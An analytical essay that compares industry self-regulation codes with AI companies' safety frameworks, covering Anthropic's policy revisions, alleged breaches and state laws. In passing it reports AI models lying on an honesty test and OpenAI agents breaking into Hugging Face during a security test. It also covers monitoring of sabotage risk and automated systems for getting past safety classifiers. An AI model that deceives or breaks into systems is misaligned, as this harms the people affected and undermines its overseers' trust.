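A code without penalties may also attract the wrong members. If outsiders can't tell members apart, firms with poor records gain the most from joining, because they can share the reputation of the better ones. King and Lenox found this adverse selection in Responsible Care, where dirtier companies were generally more likely to be members. Some large, relatively clean companies also joined, but for a different reason. DuPont, for example, accounted for so much of the industry's reputation that improving it was worthwhile even if others did nothing.

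The NAI's associate membership created a similar opportunity, though that does not show that associates behaved worse than full members.

### Why do firms accept a code at all?

A second model explains adoption. A firm accepts a code when the code costs less than the expected cost of the law it averts. If C is the cost of the code, L the cost of the law, and q₀ and q₁ the chances of a law without the code and with it, the firm accepts when

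C < (q₀ − q₁) × L.

Suppose a law would cost a firm £20 million, and a code would cut the chance that the legislature passes it from 40% to 10%. The code is then worth £6 million to the firm (0.30 × £20 million), so the firm will accept a code that costs £4 million.

Two years later, the public has lost interest in the scandal. The chance of a law is now 10% without the code and 5% with it, so the code is worth only £1 million to the firm. It still costs £4 million, so the firm has good reason to leave, ignore the rules or ask for weaker ones. But a code that cost £500,000 would still be worth keeping.

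The advertising and genetics codes diverged in roughly this way. The NAI's principles restricted its members' main business, and most members left within two years of the FTC's call for a law. British insurers gave up very little under their moratorium, and in April 2011 they agreed to extend it for six years, although the press had almost lost interest in genetics and insurance. The only news on the subject that Thomas found from 2010 was about the government mistakenly listing GAIC for abolition a year after disbanding it.

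*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) develops a fuller version of this idea. In their model, firms first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. Firms can avoid a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that the public would rather accept those limits than campaign.

How much firms offer in a voluntary code depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If it is too hard, nobody campaigns and firms offer nothing. As it gets easier, firms have to offer more. If it becomes very easy, satisfying the public may cost firms more than opposing the law, and they may again offer nothing. The first part of this pattern fits the American credit bureaus, which published their privacy guidelines after congressional hearings had shown the public how much information they held.

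Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on 17 toxic chemicals that they described as unregulated. American factories' releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might affect membership, the researchers used membership predicted from each state's education, voting and other characteristics.

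The result supports the model, but membership in conservation groups is an imperfect measure of the threat of a law, because these groups can also embarrass a factory directly. The government began publishing each factory's releases in 1989, which would have helped them do so. Maxwell and colleagues treat the published data as part of the threat because it made campaigning easier, but some companies may just have disliked the publicity.

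They also conclude that, under certain conditions, a voluntary restraint that heads off a law leaves firms and the public better off, partly because neither side has to pay for a political fight. This result needs particular caution here because the model assumes that firms can't go back on the restraint. That assumption is reasonable for a company that has rebuilt its factory to pollute less, but an advertising network can resume using data it has promised to ignore by changing a setting.

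*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials all became less supportive of strict environmental regulation when companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. Firms may therefore avoid a strict law by doing far less than it would have required.

### Did the threat of a law make firms comply?

British insurers offered the 2001 moratorium when a law looked likely, and the NAI's membership nearly doubled when the FTC returned to online tracking in 2010. Both cases fit the adoption model. The record on compliance under similar pressure is much worse. American credit bureaus failed the CBS test while Congress was considering a bill to regulate them, and British insurers used unapproved tests after a minister had threatened to ban the practice.

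One difficulty is that a law imposes costs on every firm in the industry, including those that kept the code. If a law would cost the industry £150 million, a firm with a tenth of the market would bear £15 million and its competitors the rest. A much smaller firm might reasonably assume that its own breaches would not affect whether the law passed, and that it would pay its share whether or not it kept the code.

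In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep them when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

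The compliance model predicts the finding about surveillance, since close inspection raises the chance of detection. The finding about threats is more surprising. Perhaps a firm under duress does only enough to make the threat go away. A regulator's threat against one factory differs from a minister's threat to legislate for a whole industry, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, it suggests that codes adopted in a hurry, just ahead of a bill, need more checking than others.

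Governments do not always respond that way. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, in which the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals. More than 1,200 firms joined. Innes and Sam found evidence that firms took part partly because they expected regulators to inspect them less, and that regulators did. Pollution fell, so the arrangement seems to have worked here. But a regulator that inspects firms less because they joined a code also makes it easier for them to break it.

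### How much did wide coverage help?

The three bureaus that promised to remove medical debts dominated their market, so no large competitor could gain by refusing to join. Australia's franchising code failed partly because about 35% of franchise systems never joined.

But several other codes failed despite good coverage. The payday lenders' charter covered most of its market, yet officials concluded that self-regulation was not working effectively. The NAI also covered nearly the whole market at first, then lost most of its members. High initial coverage shows that firms found a code acceptable, perhaps because it required little of them or because they expected to be able to leave.

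Wide coverage seems to matter more to the people deciding whether a law is necessary. In the experiments on environmental programmes, support for regulation fell most when every company in the industry had joined. But wide coverage does not always prevent a law. Australia's Parliament replaced a moratorium that covered nearly the whole life insurance market.

### The same insurers before and after 2001

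Of the cases in the record, the two British genetics codes come closest to a controlled comparison. Insurers broke the first code but apparently complied with the second, even though the industry and the tests were the same and genetic results had little value throughout.

The rule had become much clearer. Ministers and insurers had disagreed about what the first code required, but from November 2001 an insurer that asked about a breast cancer test for a £200,000 policy was plainly in breach. The expected penalty had risen too. The government gave GAIC the job of monitoring compliance, according to Hansard, and a tribunal could impose unlimited fines. Insurers had also just been through a damaging parliamentary inquiry.

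All these changes came within a few months, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. It does weaken the claim that low value is a sufficient explanation. It also suggests adding clarity to the list, because a firm can more easily excuse a breach, to itself and others, when people disagree about what it promised.

### Is a revision keeping up or backing out?

A firm that can revise its code has a third option besides keeping its promise or breaking it. The insurer in the earlier example faces a 20% chance of detection and a £15 million penalty, so its expected penalty is £3 million. If better technology raised its gain from the forbidden information to £5 million, breaking the code would pay. But if the insurer could rewrite the code to allow that use, it could gain the full £5 million without a breach and keep a perfect compliance record.

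Codes still need to allow revisions, and outsiders need a way to judge those revisions. The NAI's first principles became outdated as new tracking methods emerged, and inflation is reducing the real value of the British £500,000 threshold.

A useful sign of whether a code will hold is whether the people who must agree to change it include anyone who would lose from a weaker rule, such as patients. British insurers need the government's consent to use another genetic test, while the NAI could drop its universal opt-out requirement by itself. But consent does little to protect a code if the body that gives it wants the same thing as the industry. In August 1999, a British trade official wrote privately that GAIC's credibility would be at risk if the Huntington's test did not pass. In October 2000, the Government Actuary, writing for the actuarial profession, urged GAIC to accept a lower standard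 of evidence. The committee approved the test before the end of the year.

Firms need notice before a code gets stricter so they can prepare, and the public needs notice before one gets looser so it can object. Nash describes how the chemical industry's association at first set no deadline for Responsible Care, then in 1996 gave its members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice. In 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. The NAI allowed two months at most between publishing its looser framework and putting it into effect.

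Published reasons let outsiders check whether a change goes further than the problem requires. The NAI explained that its definitions conflicted with those in state laws. This conflict justified adopting the states' definitions, but the NAI also ended its guaranteed opt-out for people in states whose laws offered none, which the conflict did not require. The pressure on GAIC's standards was harder to judge because the correspondence stayed private until Thomas obtained it under freedom of information law in 2009 and 2010.

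A code can also protect people who relied on a promise that is later weakened or withdrawn. Australian insurers, for example, eventually promised not to penalise customers later for earlier tests. A firm that makes this kind of commitment has less to gain from retreating.

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, the NAI revised its code in 2008 without needing outside approval, and the change brought new tracking methods under its rules. In doubtful cases, a firm is probably backing out of its commitment if it loosens a rule soon after the rule starts to cost it money and offers no other protection in its place, however carefully it explains the decision.

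## Have AI companies kept their safety frameworks, and how have they revised them?

AI companies have kept some of the promises in their frameworks, and critics have documented several apparent breaches. But the frameworks have changed more through revisions than through breaches. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew its promise to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. Nine months later it announced that it had nonetheless delayed training its next model.

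### One threshold, from test to release

A safety framework specifies a dangerous ability, how to test for it, the safeguards that ability requires, and the decision that follows. Anthropic has completed all four steps for its chemical and biological weapons threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defines the threshold as the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Earlier versions had a similar threshold.

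Testing has not established how large the risk is. According to Anthropic (2026), its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to test this, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

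The required safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. The safeguards also include rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as though it had crossed the threshold, and released it in May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on. If Anthropic had been unable to put them in place, its policy at the time would have committed it to pause.

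This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Anthropic built better classifiers because its policy required them, and outsiders can test those classifiers by trying to get past them. But the company found the safeguards manageable, so the case does not show what it would have done if they had caused a long delay.

### Eight revisions in less than three years

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. On 2 December, its policy page still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as the current version. The directions in this table are judgements about how each revision affected Anthropic's obligations, and they sometimes differ from the company's own description.

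| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First policy, including a promise to pause | Start |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gap between full tests; wider exception for rivals' conduct; new threshold for AI research; more internal checks | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two; end of the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
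| 2.2, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | End of the promise to pause; new risk reports and public safety goals | Loosened on pausing, tightened on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | More precise AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2, April 2026 | New powers over outside reviews for the company's trust | Tightened |
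| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Probably loosened |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff with access to full risk reports; disclosure of redactions | Mostly loosened |

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it acknowledged that a review of the first year had found four ways it had fallen short of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic had also replaced a test named in the policy without updating the policy, and in one area it had not designed tests to show the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe.

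These breaches were small, and few companies in any industry publish a list of their breaches. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders could not check whether three months had been too short.

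The timing of version 2.2 looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it had to meet that standard for the release of Claude Opus 4. Of the insiders the standard had to protect against, the policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new wording excluded every sophisticated insider, as well as any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that stolen weights were a less likely route to a biological attack than a trick that let many users get past the safeguards.

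One of the later revisions, version 3.2, clearly tightened Anthropic's framework. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Version 3.3 is harder to classify. Previously, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. It must now be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that made the team's specialist twice as productive might have met the old test but would not meet the new one. Anthropic said it wanted to match the threshold more closely to the danger it was worried about.

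### What happened to the promise to pause?

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with its safety requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

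Anthropic's safety framework always had an exception for what rivals did, and the company widened it over time. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, though the views are their own. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass one of the framework's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

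Under version 3.0, Anthropic now promises a modest set of safeguards, including ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. It recommends stronger ones for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. These include security good enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that can greatly accelerate research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker.

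Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build a model of this kind, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, nor does the second, because one rival's safeguards are so poor. Anthropic may therefore go ahead, even if it considers the risk unacceptable. Anthropic expects roughly this situation, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that America's leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

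Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still choose to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a clarification, because Anthropic had always been free to pause voluntarily. This wording doesn't specify any event that would require a pause or a minimum length for one.

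### Why did Anthropic give up the promise?

Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

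Anthropic gives three further reasons. Its tests could not clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The American government had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety. And some of the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND has concluded that nobody can currently achieve the highest security level it defines for model weights, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

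Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also says that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model was dangerous could have triggered a ruinous delay (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. He also thinks that the company knew too little in 2023 to choose its binding promises well.

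His argument about honesty is the most persuasive. The company that loses from a delay also interprets the ambiguous test, so a stricter penalty can make its interpretation less honest. Another solution was to let someone else interpret the test, but Anthropic has moved only part of the way towards that. Version 3.0 of its framework requires an outside review only when a risk report both covers a model that can greatly accelerate research and leaves out important information.

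The argument about competitors is a weaker reason for this change, because the old policy already had an exception to account for them. To use it, Anthropic would have had to announce that it was lowering its safeguards and explain why. Under version 3.0 it can proceed without that announcement, but if it justifies doing so by arguing that its rivals are just as dangerous, it must publish an analysis. Its board and the trust must then approve the report.

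Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company won't keep. They also value the risk reports, which cover models used only inside Anthropic and explain why it decided to continue. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports, and that Anthropic still largely grades itself. They suggest it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

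### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, thinks Anthropic broke its promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the company with announcing the change before it had to choose between keeping the promise and going ahead with a model. But he argues that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and that the company had let them believe it was firm.

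The evidence for that belief is fairly good. In an online discussion, a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, accepts that he and others presented the commitments as much more binding than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

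Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revisions. Thomas also thinks critics have taken Hubinger's reply out of context. By the definition used for the older codes, withdrawing the promise loosened the policy but did not breach it, because nobody has shown that Anthropic trained or released a model the old policy forbade.

Yet a revision can let people down as badly as a breach. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. Thomas says staff had been able to discuss something like it since January 2025, and many had seen similar drafts for at least three months. The public had no such warning. The chief executive and another company officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Nobody outside Anthropic's governance had to agree.

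### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI research has changed more often than any other. Anthropic worries that models able to do most of the work of improving AI could speed up progress enough to bring every other danger sooner.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had two thresholds for AI's ability to do research. A model would reach the lower one when it could fully replace a junior researcher working remotely. Anthropic would then have to explain publicly how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and kept the higher one, which required AI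 to achieve two years of progress in one year.

Version 3.1 clarified what this meant. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each triple in a normal year, making AI training nine times as effective. Two years' progress in one would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output would fall well short of that. Even if it brought two years' progress in methods in one year, computing power would still only triple, so training would be 27 times as effective (3 × 9).

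Version 3.4 also excluded cases in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools restored it to normal. The tools would have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company reasons that progress in this case might continue steadily instead of accelerating. It also added a second test, which is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Meeting either test crosses the threshold.

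These changes make sense individually. Together, they moved a threshold further away while Anthropic's models were approaching it.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. The next day, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in a document for its planned share sale that it had nevertheless met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

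METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already questioned Anthropic's earlier judgement. It examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), with access to a great deal of unpublished information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the review, but METR could disclose that material had been removed.

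This is better evidence than most of the older codes produced, and it supports one of the arguments for version 3.0. A company that no longer has to pause when it crosses a threshold has less reason to deny crossing it. But the announcement also has weaker consequences. Version 3.4 calls for research into better security, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, and risk reports with outside review. It requires a delay only if one of the two promises about competitors applies.

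Anthropic has also reported progress on its public safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished building an automated system for finding ways around its weapons classifiers, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat everyone in Anthropic's reward programme for outsiders. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, so the evidence is self-reported, though unusually specific.

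### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind may do if rivals are careless

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025, has two main capability levels. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

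Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. In the February 2025 version, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because it can apply even if no rival has released a dangerous model. A third version, published in September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

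Clauses like these are reasonable for each company but could weaken every company's safeguards at once. If one careless developer releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax a safeguard. Google DeepMind could then point to two companies that lack it as a reason to relax its own. Both companies would have followed their own frameworks, but the least careful developer would have influenced their rules.

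Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes a small offsetting commitment. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Scores on the White House and Seoul commitments

Companies have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

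*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed list of criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54% (17 × 16 ÷ 5).

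A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had met the criteria. The company might still have excellent security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little companies let outsiders verify than of how often they broke their word. That is still a serious finding, because the promise was mainly meant to reassure the public.

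In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with this second promise, because the company now reserves the right to continue at a level of risk that it would like the whole industry to avoid. But the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so a company can lower its obligations without openly breaking the commitments.

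Twelve companies have published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%. The study assessed what companies had promised, not whether they did it, so a low score doesn't mean that a company failed to follow its framework.

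### The best documented alleged breaches

The Midas Project, an American group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, keeps a public record of changes to the companies' safety frameworks and possible violations of them. Gallagher describes the main cases in the record and includes the companies' replies.

| Company | Alleged breach | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Released a model that exceeded its limit for dishonesty | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
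| OpenAI | Released a model without the safeguards its cybersecurity rating required | The rule was ambiguous and applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods |
| Google | Released a much more capable system without publishing new risk tests | Tests of the earlier model applied, and additional tests had shown that the system was safe |

The case against xAI, Elon Musk's company, is the simplest. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI could defend the release more easily if the framework had already made an exception for coding models. Gallagher argues that dishonesty is at least as dangerous in a model that writes and runs software as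 in one that only chats. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

xAI's framework was also late. The company published a draft consisting mostly of placeholders in February 2025, the Seoul deadline, and took another six months to replace it.

Whether OpenAI kept its framework depends on how one reads its rules. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the extra safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability for which it said it had no robust test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee,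 both found the wording clear. As with British insurers before 2001, the company and its critics disagreed about what it had promised, and no independent body could settle the question before the release.

Google had promised new tests whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it was based on. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. This is a reasonable guess, but only Google's internal records could confirm it. Google's reply suggests it did run more tests, in which case the failure was mainly one of disclosure.

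These three cases can't be used to estimate a breach rate, because the Midas Project looks for violations and nobody has published a matching list of releases that followed the rules. The cases do show that outsiders can check some kinds of promise more easily than others. The case against xAI relies only on a date and a number that the company itself published, while those against OpenAI and Google depend on contested wording or facts that aren't public.

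### The delay of November 2026

There is also evidence of restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was forced to pause its own model training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by the company's chief executive on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably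 behaves as its developers intend. He also wrote that no security or safety incident had caused the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). These steps make the delay more credible, because the company gave something up by taking them even if it would not have been ready to start pretraining in November.

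One reader on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for the next stage of work on those models. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the company's original schedule. Another reader thought a fake pause was unlikely because an employee would probably expose it.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, and it could matter a lot to a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is a borderline case, and its cost will depend partly on what competitors release during the delay.

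The delay does not show that the Responsible Scaling Policy is binding, because Amodei presented it as a proactive choice based on a higher standard for the next generation of models and did not attribute it to either of the policy's two promises to delay. Anthropic could therefore end the delay whenever it decided its security and alignment were good enough. Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies' earlier temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic's old promise to pause had at least offered some predictability, because the company had published the conditions in advance.

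## How much of the AI frameworks has become law?

California has required the largest AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Neither state decides what companies must promise in their frameworks, so a company can choose its capability thresholds and change them, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their frameworks contain.

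### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Most of its rules apply to "large frontier developers", companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it applies. It must also cover the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

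The company must publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments. It must send summaries about models used only inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

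California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Following a framework and rewriting it

Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing any model that scores above 50% on a test of bioweapons knowledge unless filters block the model's dangerous answers. The company's new model scores 62%, and the filters aren't ready.

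If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks SB 53. But it could first raise the threshold to 70%, following whatever procedure its framework sets for changes, and then release the model without breaching the framework. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it would have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public might learn about the weaker limit only after the release.

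A false justification could violate SB 53, because the law bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But the law does not require the justification to be good. It also leaves "material modification" undefined, though moving a threshold by 20 points would surely qualify.

The duty to comply gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that commits a company to "consider" filters is much harder to break than one that commits it to install them. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and no evidence shows that the law caused the change, but keeping the promise had become legally riskier.

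There is a serious case for letting companies decide what their frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, argues that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by making companies disclose their practices and letting officials check them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

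SB 53 is weak on checking whether companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

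The main difference is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee the law and can write rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The office might use that power to demand more detail from companies, but has not had the chance yet. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general will also enforce some of the duties.

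New York's legislators cut penalties as sharply as California's had. The maximum was originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the final figures as $1 million and $3 million, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures.

Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, observes that the states' most ambitious AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

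### Why the European code is different

The EU's rules come from a statute and a voluntary code that supports it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter must write a framework covering four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. It must give the framework and any updates to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It only has to publish a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

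OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the EU AI Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

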